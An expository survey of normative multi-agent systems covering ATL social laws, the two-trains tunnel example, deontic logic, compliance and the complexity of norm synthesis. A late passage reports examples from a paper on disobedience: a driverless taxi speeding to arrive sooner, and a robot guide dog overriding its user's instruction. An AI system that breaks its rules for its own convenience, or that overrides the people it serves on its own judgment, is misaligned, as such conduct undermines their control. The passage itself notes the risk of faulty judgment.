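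The appendix to Wu and colleagues' paper on auctions for prohibitions contains a longer specification of this kind. Two agents collect data in their own caches and must transfer it to a shared storage device when the caches fill up, but they must not write at the same time. The designer attaches a value to each of eleven properties. The most valuable, worth 30, is the safety property that the system never enters the error state. The other ten concern powers. One, worth 12, is that agent 2 is always able to gain control of the storage eventually. Another, worth 4, is that whenever agent 1 has control, it can keep control at the next step.

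These two powers conflict. If agent 1 can always extend its control by one more step, it can keep control forever, and agent 2 cannot ensure that its own turn will come. Wu and colleagues tabulate eight candidate laws. The one with the highest total value, 106, requires each agent to write when it has control, so that control passes to the other. The law with the highest profit omits this requirement, so one agent can hold on to the storage and the other is not guaranteed a turn.

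### Social laws and effectiveness

Van der Hoek and colleagues define a *social law* as a pair (φ, β). The *objective* φ is an ATL formula describing what the designer wants to achieve. The *behavioural constraint* β maps each action to the set of states in which the law forbids it. Some later papers, including those by Wu and colleagues and by Ågotnes and colleagues, use "social law" to mean only the constraint.

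The first objective for the trains is that they do not crash:

O1 = ¬(in_E ∧ in_W)

The constraint β1 is meant to secure it. It has three prohibitions:

- When both trains are waiting (q5), the eastbound train must not move.
- When the eastbound train is waiting and the westbound one is in the tunnel (q6), the eastbound train must not move.
- When the westbound train is waiting and the eastbound one is in the tunnel (q7), the westbound train must not move.

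In symbols, β1(move_E) = {q5, q6} and β1(move_W) = {q7}, while β1 assigns the empty set to both idling actions.

*Implementing* a constraint means deleting from the system every transition that involves a forbidden action. Van der Hoek and colleagues write the result as S † β. The states and their labels do not change. Constraints must be *reasonable*, which means that they leave every agent at least one action in every state. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) handles unreasonable laws differently. If a law forbids all of an agent's actions in some state, it does not apply to that agent there, so the agent may take any of them. An overly strict law could therefore leave a train unrestricted in the most dangerous state.

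Implementing β1 deletes six transitions, two each from q5, q6 and q7, but only three of them lead to a crash. The harmless ones include the transition from q6 in which the westbound train leaves as the eastbound one enters. They are deleted too because β1 restricts each train's own actions, and the eastbound train does not control whether the westbound one leaves. Wu and colleagues mention the logic Co-ATL, whose constraints apply to the joint actions of groups. A designer could use it to forbid only the three combinations that cause a crash, but the trains would then have to coordinate to avoid them.

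A social law (φ, β) is *effective* in a system S if, after implementation, the objective always holds whatever the agents do:

S † β, q0 ⊨ ⟨⟨⟩⟩□φ

The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true at the given state of the given system. The law (O1, β1) is effective because the trains can never reach q8 from q0 once the six transitions are gone. Checking a given law this way takes time polynomial in the size of the system and the formula, but finding a suitable constraint is much harder in general.

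The definition needs the box because O1 alone describes a single moment. *Conservative Social Laws* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge) uses a simpler version of the framework with branching-time logic, in which a law is effective if φ is true in the initial state. A designer using that version must include "always" in the objective. Otherwise O1 would hold under any constraint, because the trains start away from the tunnel.

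Van der Hoek and colleagues show that deleting transitions preserves universal properties, which are built from "whatever anyone does" formulas without negating them. A smaller set of possible histories cannot contain a new exception. Nor can deletion let all the agents acting together achieve anything they couldn't before. However, it can increase or reduce the power of one agent or a smaller group, as in the golden mean problem.

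### Focal states

The requirement in Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model concerns these individual powers. They call some states *focal states*, meaning those that an agent may want to reach. A useful social law lets each agent make a plan to get from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They also build the law into the definition of an action. For example, the possible results of turning left at a junction depend on the traffic rules in force, so an agent can plan a turn without knowing exactly what every other driver is doing.

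In ATL, their objective contains one clause for every agent *i* and every pair of focal states *f* and *g*:

at_i(f) → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇at_i(g)

The arrow means "if … then", so the clause means "if agent *i* is at *f*, it can ensure that it eventually gets to *g*". The translation is not quite exact, because a plan in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model depends only on the agent's own state, while an ATL strategy can depend on the state of the whole system.

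According to Ågotnes and colleagues, the later framework allowed any logical formula as the objective, so the focal-state requirement became one objective among many. A designer can now also require that a common store never fall below 4 units, a condition that does not concern which states an agent can reach.

### Safe trains that never move

The objective can be any formula, including one that is too weak. Let β2 be the constraint that forbids either train to move in any state. This constraint is reasonable because a train can always idle. Under β2 the trains stay in q0 forever and never crash, so (O1, β2) is also effective. Shoham and Tennenholtz had given the same warning about their robots on a grid.

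Suppose the designer notices that β1 also has a gap, since it allows a train to sit in the tunnel indefinitely, and adds that a train in the tunnel must be able to leave at the next step. For each train *i*, the new clause is

in_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○away_i

O2 consists of O1 together with these two clauses. β2 secures O2 as well, although O2 may seem to require some movement. Each clause applies only when a train is in the tunnel, and under β2 no train ever gets there, so both clauses are *vacuously* true.

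Van der Hoek and colleagues excluded β2 with a fuller objective. It consists of O1 and three clauses for each train:

- away_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇waiting_i
- waiting_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇(in_i ∧ O1)
- in_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○away_i

This objective, O3, requires that a train that is away can ensure that it reaches the entrance, a waiting train can ensure that it eventually enters without a crash, and a train in the tunnel can leave at the next step. The middle clause must repeat O1 because a train that enters and crashes is also in the tunnel. Apart from safety, O3 is the focal-state requirement with "away", "waiting" and "in" as the focal states, since a train that can take each step of the circuit can get from any position to any other.

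O3 already fails in q0 under β2, because each train is away and cannot reach the entrance. It also fails under β1. In q6, for example, the westbound train may stay in the tunnel forever, and the eastbound train cannot prevent this.

### Does β3 work?

Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore introduced β3, which keeps the prohibitions of β1 and also forbids the trains to linger in the tunnel. The westbound train may not idle in q2 or q6, and the eastbound train may not idle in q4 or q7. They state that β3 secures the fuller objective. A reader can check this by confirming that each train has the power O3 requires in each of the eight states without a crash.

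| State | Possible next states under β3 | Eastbound train | Westbound train |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0, q1, q3, q5 | can reach the entrance | can reach the entrance |
| q1 | q1, q2, q5, q6 | can reach the entrance | can enter |
| q2 | q0, q3 | can reach the entrance | leaves |
| q3 | q3, q4, q5, q7 | can enter | can reach the entrance |
| q4 | q0, q1 | leaves | can reach the entrance |
| q5 | q5, q6 | **cannot ensure entry** | can enter |
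| q6 | q3 | can enter after q3 | leaves |
| q7 | q1 | leaves | can enter after q1 |

The claim fails in q5, where both trains are waiting. There the eastbound train must idle, but β3 lets the westbound one move or idle. If the westbound train idles at every step, the system stays in q5 and the eastbound train waits for ever. The trains can reach q5 from q0 in a single step, so O3 does not always hold after implementation, and (O3, β3) is not effective. Van der Hoek and colleagues' diagram also allows a waiting train to idle, so the result does not depend on an oddity of the transition table.

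The formula ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ O1) requires a strategy that works against everything the westbound train is allowed to do, including waiting for no reason. One could still defend β3 by arguing that a westbound train with a clear run has no reason to wait. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reason this way, noting that β1 does not guarantee progress and assuming that trains leave the tunnel at the first opportunity. In their analysis of q5, a selfish westbound train prefers to move, so the eastbound train can safely let it go first. That may be a good prediction, but it relies on knowing what the westbound train wants.

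Weakening the objective would also let β3 satisfy it. If the middle clause required only that the two trains *together* can get the waiting one into the tunnel, ⟨⟨E, W⟩⟩ would replace ⟨⟨i⟩⟩, and q5 would satisfy the clause. But β1 would then satisfy the objective too, since cooperative trains do not linger in the tunnel, and the new prohibitions in β3 would be unnecessary.

The repair adds to β3 a prohibition on the westbound train idling in q5. The only transition from q5 now leads to q6, where the westbound train has to leave. This leads to q3, and the eastbound train can enter at the next step. The eastbound train previously had no guarantee of ever entering, but now needs at most three steps. The other entries in the table stay the same, so O3 holds in every reachable state and the repaired law is effective.

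Any constraint that secures O3 and lets the trains reach q5 must make one train idle there while the other moves. It cannot allow both to move, because they could crash, so at least one must idle. If the other may idle as well, the first has no guarantee of ever entering. The designer must choose which train goes first, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that β1 favours the westbound one.

A symmetric rule can leave both trains waiting for ever. In Galimullin and Kuijer's framework, the condition for allowing an action can itself be an ATL formula, so a rule could let each waiting train move only if that train can ensure that it will be alone in the tunnel at the next step. In q5, neither train can ensure this, so both must idle for ever. O1 therefore holds, but O3 does not.

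Two of the prohibitions in β3, however, are unnecessary. In q2, the westbound train is in the tunnel and the eastbound train is away. If the westbound train stays there, the eastbound train can still reach the entrance, which puts the system in q6, where the westbound train must leave. The same holds for the eastbound train in q4. The repaired law can therefore allow a train to stay in the tunnel while the other is not waiting, and it still secures O3 with six prohibitions instead of eight.

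### What else a formula can let through

Vacuous truth is easy to miss in longer specifications. One of the laws that Wu and colleagues tabulate forbids agent 2 ever to apply for control of the shared storage. The designer's list rewards a law with 10 points if agent 2 can write immediately when it has control, and 4 if it can keep control. Both properties count as satisfied because agent 2 never has control, so 14 of the law's 86 points come from guarantees about a situation it prevents. As a safeguard, other properties on the list require that agent 2 be able to gain control, and the law gets no points for those.

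A formula about the order of events can be satisfied in an equally unhelpful way. In the oxygen-tank example of Galimullin and colleagues, two robots must bring the tank to a man called Bob without first taking it onto a warm balcony. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. The researchers give one robot the ability to move right and forbid the other to move left until the tank has reached Bob. Whatever the robots then do, the tank gets to the balcony only after it has been in Bob's room, as the formula requires. But the formula also holds if the robots push against each other in the salon forever and Bob never gets his oxygen, so a designer who wants delivery has to require it separately.

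O3 has a similar limit, although here it may be intended. It gives each train the power to go round the circuit but does not require either to use it, so two trains that idle in q0 for ever satisfy it. If the designer wants actual traffic, the objective must include liveness, for example that both trains enter the tunnel again and again whatever they choose. The designer could ensure this by forbidding idling wherever the repaired law allows a train to move. From q0 the trains would then go to q5 and q6, and then repeat the cycle q3, q7, q1, q6, in which each train enters the tunnel once every four steps. But each train would have exactly one legal action in every state, so the trains could no longer decide when to travel, as they can with O3.

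Designers can also write the agents' freedom into the objective, which van der Hoek and colleagues do by adding basic statements about which actions are legal. One of their objectives is that the trains never crash and are both always allowed to move. No constraint can achieve this, because trains that are always allowed to move could move at the same time twice from q0 and crash. If only the eastbound train must always be allowed to move, it is enough to forbid the westbound train to move in q5 or q7 or to idle in q6.

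## How are the norms themselves represented, and what does compliance mean?

A behavioural constraint such as β1 is only a list of forbidden actions, which is enough to prove that obedient trains never crash. But the model does not cover what happens after a train enters the tunnel illegally, so the list does not specify whether the driver should brake, reverse or sound the horn. The list also does not distinguish actions that an authority has expressly permitted from actions that nobody thought to forbid. And if two authorities issue lists that together forbid everything a train could do, neither list specifies which one prevails.

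As Governatori (2014) points out in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, a history that breaks an obligation is illegal but does not contradict the system's description, and the agent may still be able to make amends.

### Norms as conditional rules

Researchers therefore usually write a norm as a rule with conditions and a consequence. The 2013 volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues uses the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's list of what a complete prescription must state: who is bound by it (the bearer), which action it concerns, in what circumstances it applies, and whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Part of β1 then becomes "If the westbound train is in the tunnel, the eastbound train is forbidden to enter."

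A norm is also in force for a set time, which can differ from the time when its effects hold. For example, a speed limit may apply from June to August, while a fine for breaking it remains payable in September. Some effects, such as the duty to compensate for damage, last until something ends them. Others last only as long as their conditions do, such as the duty not to smoke while inside a public building. Governatori also distinguishes *maintenance* obligations, whose content must hold at every moment while they are in force, from *achievement* obligations, whose content must hold at least once in that period. Keeping a tunnel clear is a maintenance obligation, and paying a bill within a week is an achievement obligation.

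One of the ten guidelines by Boella and colleagues is to distinguish norms from the obligations, prohibitions and permissions they produce. The rule "Whoever borrows a book must return it within a month" exists even if nobody borrows anything, but a particular reader has an obligation only after borrowing a book. Logicians say that the obligation is *detached* from the norm. The distinction also helps with Jørgensen's dilemma, which Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) discuss in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. An order such as "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it seemingly cannot be a premise or conclusion in a logical argument. But the statement that John ought to leave, according to the norms in force, is true or false. A formal system can therefore store the norms as rules, add the facts, and work out which such statements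 are true.

### Regulative and constitutive norms

The norms so far are *regulative*, meaning they tell agents what they must, must not or may do. *Constitutive* norms define what something counts as. The philosopher John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as a five-euro note.

In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre compare two ways of keeping people off fenced fields. The legislator can forbid entering a fenced field, or can use a constitutive norm to declare that a fenced field counts as property and then forbid trespassing on property. Both designs produce the same violations in the same situations. If the legislator later wants to exempt fields beside a river, the second design only requires a declaration that such fields do not count as property. Every regulative norm that mentions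 property can stay as it is, although this design needs a larger set of rules.

Constitutive norms also give agents powers, which differ from permissions. In an example from the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, church authorities forbid a priest to marry a mixed-religion couple unless both promise to bring up their children in the church's faith. If the priest marries them without the promise, he may be punished, but the ceremony still counts as a marriage.

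Such definitions can affect whether a global property holds. Suppose a norm forbids trains from entering an occupied tunnel, and a tunnel counts as occupied only while a locomotive is inside. A train could then obey the norm and still hit the last wagons of the train ahead.

### When a duty has been broken

In the standard system of deontic logic, "it is obligatory that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which everything is as it should be. The system assumes that at least one such world exists. "It is permitted that p" means that the negation of p is not obligatory.

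This works badly for *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which arise when someone has broken another obligation. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot invented some regulations for a holiday cottage that show why:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.

The owner has put up a fence, so a sensible reader concludes that the owner has broken the ban and that the fence should at least be white. But the two obvious ways to write the colour rule in standard deontic logic both fail.

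Suppose a set of regulations bans fences but also says, "If there is a fence, then it is obligatory that there is a white fence." If there is a fence, the second rule implies that every ideal world contains a white one. The ban implies that no ideal world contains any fence, so the regulations contradict each other.

The other is "It is obligatory that, if there is a fence, it is white." This is consistent, but it follows from the ban alone. No ideal world has a fence, so it is vacuously true in every ideal world that any fence is white. It is equally true that any fence is black, so the logic cannot distinguish the colour rule from its opposite.

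A world with a white fence is still not ideal. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) points out that a division into ideal and non-ideal worlds does not distinguish between breaking only the main duty and breaking the secondary one as well. Logicians in the 1960s therefore ranked the worlds. For the cottage, no fence is best, a white fence is next, and any other fence is worst. A conditional obligation holds if its content is true in the best worlds that satisfy its condition. The best worlds with a fence have a white one, so if there is a fence, it ought to be white.

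*Input/output logic*, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, works directly with the rules. It takes the facts as input and collects the consequences of every rule whose conditions they meet. If the result contradicts the facts, it looks for sets of rules that avoid the contradiction and are as large as possible. In the cautious version, something is obligatory only if all these sets produce it. In the cottage example, the ban produces "no fence", which contradicts the facts. Without the ban, the colour rule produces the duty to have a white fence.

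However, the result no longer includes the ban on fences, so the owner learns what colour the fence should be, but not that having a fence is a violation or that it should come down. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the *drowning problem*. They also report that some researchers doubt whether contrary-to-duty obligations need more work, given how much logicians have written about them. New treatments still appear, including *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026).

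### Defeasible rules and conflicts

Antonino Rotolo and his co-authors keep the broken duty in view by using *defeasible* rules, whose conclusions normally follow but can be defeated. As Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) set it out in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, a normative system consists of facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, which lists which rules are stronger than which others. The cottage regulations can be written as a single rule:

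⇒ₒ no fence ⊗ white fence

The arrow with the subscript O introduces an obligation. The symbol ⊗ means that if the bearer violates the duty on its left, the duty on its right takes effect. Once the owner builds a fence, both duties follow, and the conflict between "no fence" and the facts is recorded as a violation.

Prakken and Sergot's regulations also require a fence if the cottage is near a cliff:

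cliff ⇒ₒ fence

For a cottage near a cliff, this rule conflicts with the ban. An obligation follows only if a rule for it applies and each applicable rule for the opposite is overridden by a stronger rule for the obligation. If neither rule is stronger, neither duty follows, and the owner may choose whether to have a fence. But the cliff rule covers a special case, so lawyers would normally give it priority. With that ranking, the owner must have a fence and violates nothing by building one.

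In the rule with ⊗, the duty to have a white fence arises only if the owner has violated the ban on fences. The ban doesn't apply near a cliff, so a fence there can be any colour. A separate rule, "if there is a fence, it must be white", would apply to every fence, including one near a cliff. Governatori therefore distinguishes *compensatory* obligations, which require an actual violation, from ordinary contrary-to-duty obligations, which require only that a fact is true, here that there is a fence.

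Besides giving priority to the more specific rule, lawyers settle conflicts by preferring the rule from the higher authority or the one enacted later. These principles can themselves conflict. If a national authority had issued the fence ban and a village council the cliff rule, the ban would take priority by authority even though the cliff rule is more specific. Sometimes none of the principles helps. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention the international payments network SWIFT, which had to disclose customer information under American anti-terrorism law and withhold it under European law. Authority can't settle this conflict because neither legislature outranks the other.

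Specificity also cannot be applied automatically. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that specificity may interfere with the possibility of violating a norm. A separate colour rule would be more specific than the ban, because it would apply only where there is a fence, and it would conflict with the ban, because a white fence is a fence. If the more specific rule always won, the owner could escape the ban by building a white fence. The legislator must therefore specify that the cliff rule is an exception to the ban and the colour rule is not.

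Permissions often work as exceptions too. For example, a city might ban private cars on weekends when the air is badly polluted, but allow emergency journeys. Governatori and colleagues represent such exceptions with a permissive rule or a *defeater*, which can block a conclusion but not establish one. Either lifts the ban without creating a duty to drive, whereas a stronger rule that introduced an obligation would require people to drive in an emergency.

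They call an explicit permission of this kind *strong*. A *weak* permission exists merely because nothing forbids the action. The difference matters when there are several authorities. According to the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, a lower authority cannot prohibit what a higher authority has explicitly permitted, but it can prohibit what is only weakly permitted.

### What compliance means

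*How Do Agents Comply with Norms?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2009) defines compliance as a relationship between two sets of specifications, one for carrying out a process and one for regulating it. At design time, before anything runs, a checker compares the agents' programs or plans with the norms. The system is compliant if every history that the programs allow satisfies the norms. At run time, a monitor compares what the agents have done so far with the norms.

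A design-time check covers situations that have not arisen yet, but it requires access to the programs, which the designer of an open system may not have. A run-time check needs only observable behaviour, but finding no violations does not show what the agents would do in other circumstances. A run-time check may also come too early to determine compliance, since a customer who has three days left to pay has neither fulfilled the obligation nor violated it.

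Compliance can also come in degrees. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or otherwise pay it with 5% interest, or failing that with 10%. The customer misses the deadline, does not pay the 5%, and then pays the full amount with 10% interest. If the contract consists of three separate rules, the customer has violated two of them. If it is a single rule whose obligations are joined by ⊗, the customer has complied with it, though to a lower degree than by paying on time.

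That seems right for late fees but not for every penalty. Governatori and colleagues use the same structure for an Australian law that forbids lending and other credit activities without a licence, on pain of a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. On this reading, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied to a lower degree. The law also provides for up to two years in prison, which suggests that the legislators did not see payment as an acceptable alternative to a licence. Governatori later allowed for duties that are triggered by a violation but don't legally compensate for it, so whoever writes the rules has to decide whether each penalty compensates for the violation.

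Checking compliance with the temporal logics used for global properties can also go wrong. Governatori invented a privacy law with three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Someone who collects it illegally can make amends by destroying it unread.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes amends for collecting the personal information, but the organisation was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, agreed without hesitation.

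Governatori translated the law into linear temporal logic, using "p happens at some point" for "p is permitted" and "p never happens" for "p is forbidden". The history satisfied all the resulting formulas. The ban on medical information had become "If personal information is never collected, medical information is never collected", which imposed nothing once the organisation had collected personal information. Governatori concedes that this shows only that one natural translation fails. One could work out by hand which histories are legal and write formulas to match, but then someone would have to do the legal reasoning before the check. Temporal logic is well suited to stating what happens in a history, but whether an agent has complied also depends on what it was permitted to do.

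### Obeying the norms and achieving the property

Agents can comply with the norms without achieving the global property, or achieve it without complying. The philosopher John Horty describes two drivers who approach each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. They can swerve in only one direction, so they collide if both swerve or if neither does. The global property is that they do not collide.

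Horty's example has no norms, but adding norms to it produces all four combinations. A *priority norm* requires the northbound driver to swerve and the southbound driver to continue, while a *courtesy norm* requires both drivers to swerve.

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Norms obeyed** | Both drivers follow the priority norm. | Both drivers follow the courtesy norm. |
| **Norms broken** | Both drivers break the priority norm: the northbound one continues and the southbound one swerves. | The northbound driver breaks the priority norm by continuing, and the southbound driver follows it. |

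Drivers who obey the courtesy norm crash. Under the priority norm, the drivers are safe only because two violations happen to cancel out. The β3 constraint for the trains failed less obviously, because both trains could obey it while the eastbound one waited forever.

A property may survive a violation by luck, or because the violation protects it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as intentional violation. In one of its examples, a driverless taxi breaks the speed limit merely to arrive sooner, and nobody is hurt because the road is empty and the weather is good. In another, a robot guide dog is supposed to obey its user, who tells it to cross at a green light, but it has detected a car running the red light and moves the other way. If safety is the property, the dog protects it by breaking the norm, because obeying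 would have put the user in danger.

Slavkovik and colleagues classify the dog's action as a *norm exception*, a violation that the agent can justify and for which it expects no sanction. Under defeasible rules, a legislator could have written the exception in advance, and the dog would have violated nothing, but no legislator can foresee every case. A dog with a faulty sensor could disobey in the same way and lead its user into traffic, so the example supports allowing justified violations only if agents can judge danger well.

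A collision therefore proves that an agent broke the norms only if the norms are effective, meaning that the property is certain to hold if every agent obeys them. Even then, a year without collisions does not prove that every agent obeyed. A perfect compliance record is good evidence of safety only if someone has shown that the norms are effective.

### Duties on groups

Norms can also apply to groups of agents, which makes it less clear who has complied. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) distinguishes the *addressees* of a norm, the *actors* who must carry it out, and the *responsibles* who answer for the result, who are often different parties. Children under 16 must attend school, so they are both addressees and actors, but their parents are responsible if the children don't attend. If a removal company contracts to move a piano but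 lacks the equipment, the company is the addressee and is responsible, while a specialist subcontractor is the actor.

Both the acting and the responsibility can fall on each member individually, a representative, or the group as a whole. The table gives an example of each combination, adapted from Aldewereld and colleagues.

| Who must act | Individuals answer | A representative answers | The group answers |
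|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member** | Each reviewer must return their reviews on time. | Employees must do a task, and management takes the blame if it goes wrong. | Each child must clean their own table, or the whole class loses its break. |
| **A representative** | The group leader must submit a report, or each student fails the course. | The secretary takes the minutes, and the chairman answers for them. | The child who broke the flowerpot must confess, or the whole class loses its break. |
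| **The group together** | More than three children may not enter a shop together. | PhD students must pack up their supervisor's office, and the supervisor takes the blame if they don't. | The children must clean the classroom together, or the whole class loses its break. |

When a duty falls on each member of a group, the members can fulfil it without consulting one another, as reviewers do when each writes a review. If one member can act for everyone, as when a project team must file a report of its meeting, the members have to agree on who will do it. If they must act together, like four people lifting a table by its corners, they also have to coordinate their timing.

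Collective prohibitions also need to be divided into individual duties. A child who enters alone doesn't break the shop's rule, and one train can't by itself break the rule that "two trains must not be in the tunnel together". Someone has to decide who gives way, as the designer of β1 did for the trains.

A joint duty cannot always be safely split into individual duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a case in which John owes Peter $1000 and, if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. Ideally, John pays and Peter writes the receipt, so one might say that they have a joint duty to do both. But splitting this into unconditional individual duties would require Peter to write a receipt even if John never paid.

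Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore let agents assume that they themselves will comply, but not that others will. Suppose a page format obliges an author to use 12-point type, and using 12-point type obliges them to set the references in 10-point. The author can derive both duties at once from the page format. Peter, however, can't assume that John will pay, so he has to wait and see.

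## How does one check norms, or compute norms, that secure the property?

Obeying norms protects a global property only if the norms are effective, and the β3 law for the two trains showed how easily a designer can misjudge that by eye. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore posed three computational problems. The *effectiveness* problem is to decide whether a given social law is effective. The *feasibility* problem is to decide whether any effective constraint exists for a given objective, and the *synthesis* problem is to compute one.

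### Checking a proposed law

To check effectiveness, a computer deletes the forbidden transitions and then runs a *model checker*, a program that works out in which states a formula is true. For the formula "robot 1 can ensure that it eventually reaches the exit", the model checker first marks the states where robot 1 is at the exit. It then marks every state where robot 1 has an action that leads to a marked state whatever the others do, and repeats this step until a pass marks no new states. Every pass but the last marks at least one new state, so there is at most one more pass than there are states. For a longer formula, the model checker first evaluates the shorter formulas it is built from. The time needed is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system and the formula.

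When a designer adds prohibitions to an effective law, how much they need to recheck depends on the property.

| Property | Example | After more prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Whatever the drivers do, they never collide. | still holds |
| Power of all agents together | The drivers can together clear the junction. | may be lost |
| Power of one agent or a smaller group | This driver can ensure that she gets across. | may be lost or gained |

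*Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives an example of such a loss. One norm requires drivers to stop if there is a car on the left of the junction, and another requires them to stop if there is a car on the right. Either norm alone prevents the collision. With both in force, two drivers at right angles still avoid a collision but lose the ability to cross the junction, because each stops for the other.

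Two authorities can therefore combine their safety rules without proving safety again, provided that the combined rules leave every agent at least one action in every state. But they have to recheck what the agents can still do.

### Does any effective law exist?

An objective is *propositional* if whether it holds in a state depends on that state alone. "The trains are not both in the tunnel" is an example. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that a propositional objective is feasible exactly when all the agents, acting together, can keep it true forever.

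To prove the equivalence, first suppose an effective constraint exists. The objective then stays true in every history that obeys the constraint, and the agents could together choose to produce one of those histories. Conversely, suppose the agents have a joint strategy that keeps the objective true. The designer can turn this strategy into a law by forbidding each agent every action except the one the strategy prescribes. Only one history is then possible, and the objective holds throughout.

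Testing whether the agents have such a strategy takes polynomial time. A program removes the states where the objective is false, then repeatedly removes any state from which every joint action leads to a removed state, until no more can be removed. The objective is feasible if the initial state remains. The program can also derive a constraint from the remaining states, so synthesis takes polynomial time too. But a law made this way dictates every move, and for the trains it could be a useless one that keeps both at their starting positions forever.

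Objectives that mention the agents' powers rule out such laws, but the theorem does not extend to these objectives. For example, suppose a robot on a charging dock can either stay or leave, and the objective is that it is docked and able to leave at the next step. The robot can keep this true for ever by staying, as long as it remains free to leave. Yet no constraint is effective, because a law that permits leaving allows the robot to undock, while one that forbids leaving removes its ability to leave. This happens because the robot's ability to leave depends on the transitions, which the law changes, whereas being docked depends only on the state.

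The theorem also fails in the other direction. Without a law, "Whatever the robot does, it will be docked at the next step" is false, so the robot cannot keep it true, but a law that bans leaving the dock makes it true.

For ATL objectives in general, feasibility is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed constraint in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable constraint exists. Trying every constraint soon becomes impractical. Even with two trains and one tunnel, a law can leave each train free, make it idle or make it move in each of the eight states before a crash, which gives 3¹⁶ possible laws, about 43 million.

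Shoham and Tennenholtz had earlier proved NP-completeness for their own version of the problem, in which a useful law lets every agent get from any focal state to any other. Their proof starts from the standard hard problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". An agent must pass through a row of states, one for each clause. In the state for the example clause, the agent can try three actions, named x, y and not-z. Action x moves the agent forward only if the law forbids action not-x, and action not-x works only if the law forbids x. A law that enables one of them therefore disables the other everywhere. Choosing a law amounts to choosing truth values, and the agent can reach the end only if those values satisfy every clause. A designer cannot settle the prohibitions one at a time, because a prohibition that helps the agent in one state may hinder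 it in another.

Synthesis is at least as hard as feasibility, since finding an effective constraint also proves that one exists, but it is not much harder. A designer with a fast feasibility test could forbid one action in one state, test whether the objective is still feasible, and keep the prohibition only if it is. Repeating this for every action in every state would produce an effective law, though again a very restrictive one. In practice, designers can use general-purpose solvers for such problems, as Ågotnes and Wooldridge did by writing the search for the best-scoring law as an integer linear program.

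### What "polynomial" leaves out

These results give running time in terms of the number of states, which multiplies with each added agent. Each train has three positions, so two trains have nine states, but twenty trains have about 3.5 billion. Each of those states has more than a million joint actions. A check that is fast for the number of states it covers can therefore still take too long to run when there are many trains.

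Shoham and Tennenholtz avoid this multiplication by letting *n* be the number of states of a single agent. They can do so because their definition of an action already includes its possible results under each candidate law, and someone must have worked out those results beforehand. Even given these results, finding a useful law is NP-complete.

They then looked for easier cases. Limiting the number of transitions out of each state to the order of log *n* does not help by itself. The problem becomes polynomial if three more conditions hold:

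- The number of focal states is fixed.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan that always passes through the same states.
- Such a plan takes at most on the order of log *n* / log log *n* steps.

With log *n* choices at each of the log *n* / log log *n* steps allowed by the last condition, there are (log *n*) to the power log *n* / log log *n* paths. This is exactly *n*, so a program can try them all. If the designer drops any of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again.

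The problem is also easy when an agent is made of separate components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. The time is again polynomial in *n*, but *n* grows exponentially with the number of components.

In *Designing minimal effective normative systems with the help of lightweight formal methods*, Hao, Kang and colleagues (2016) instead start with very few agents. They assume that the agents are interchangeable, and reason that norms which work for many agents will very probably work for two. A program searches for norms that are effective for two agents and contain nothing superfluous. It then adds agents and discards the candidates that fail, using a tool that explores every possible behaviour. When the list of candidates stops changing, a person tries to prove by induction that the remaining norms work for any number of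 agents. Only this proof covers large systems, and the program does not supply it. They applied the method to a road junction and to protocols for networks of simple devices, and obtained protocols as good as published hand-designed ones.

### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws for robots rest entirely on proofs done by hand. Ten robots on a grid of 100 by 100 points have about 10⁴⁰ joint positions, far too many for a computer to list, but the proofs hold for grids of any size.

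A move to a neighbouring point takes one unit of time and one of energy. If the robot starts from rest, the move takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. Standing still takes time but no energy. The number of rows, *n*, is even.

The second law, which gives robots with short-range sensors more choice than the snake-like loop, assumes that the number of robots, *m*, is small compared with *n*. Familiar rules such as giving way to the right quickly led to deadlocks, so Shoham and Tennenholtz spaced the one-way lanes to enclose squares of 2*m* by 2*m* points. A robot may change direction only a small fixed number of times, *k*, before it leaves the lanes. To reach a point inside a square, it enters at a set corner and moves along the bottom row until it meets another robot or reaches the end. There it waits 2*n* + *ckm* time units. It then crosses the square in exactly 4*m* − 2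 steps, visiting its goal on the way, and leaves by a set route. Because all robots cross at the same pace, one that enters later cannot catch up with one ahead.

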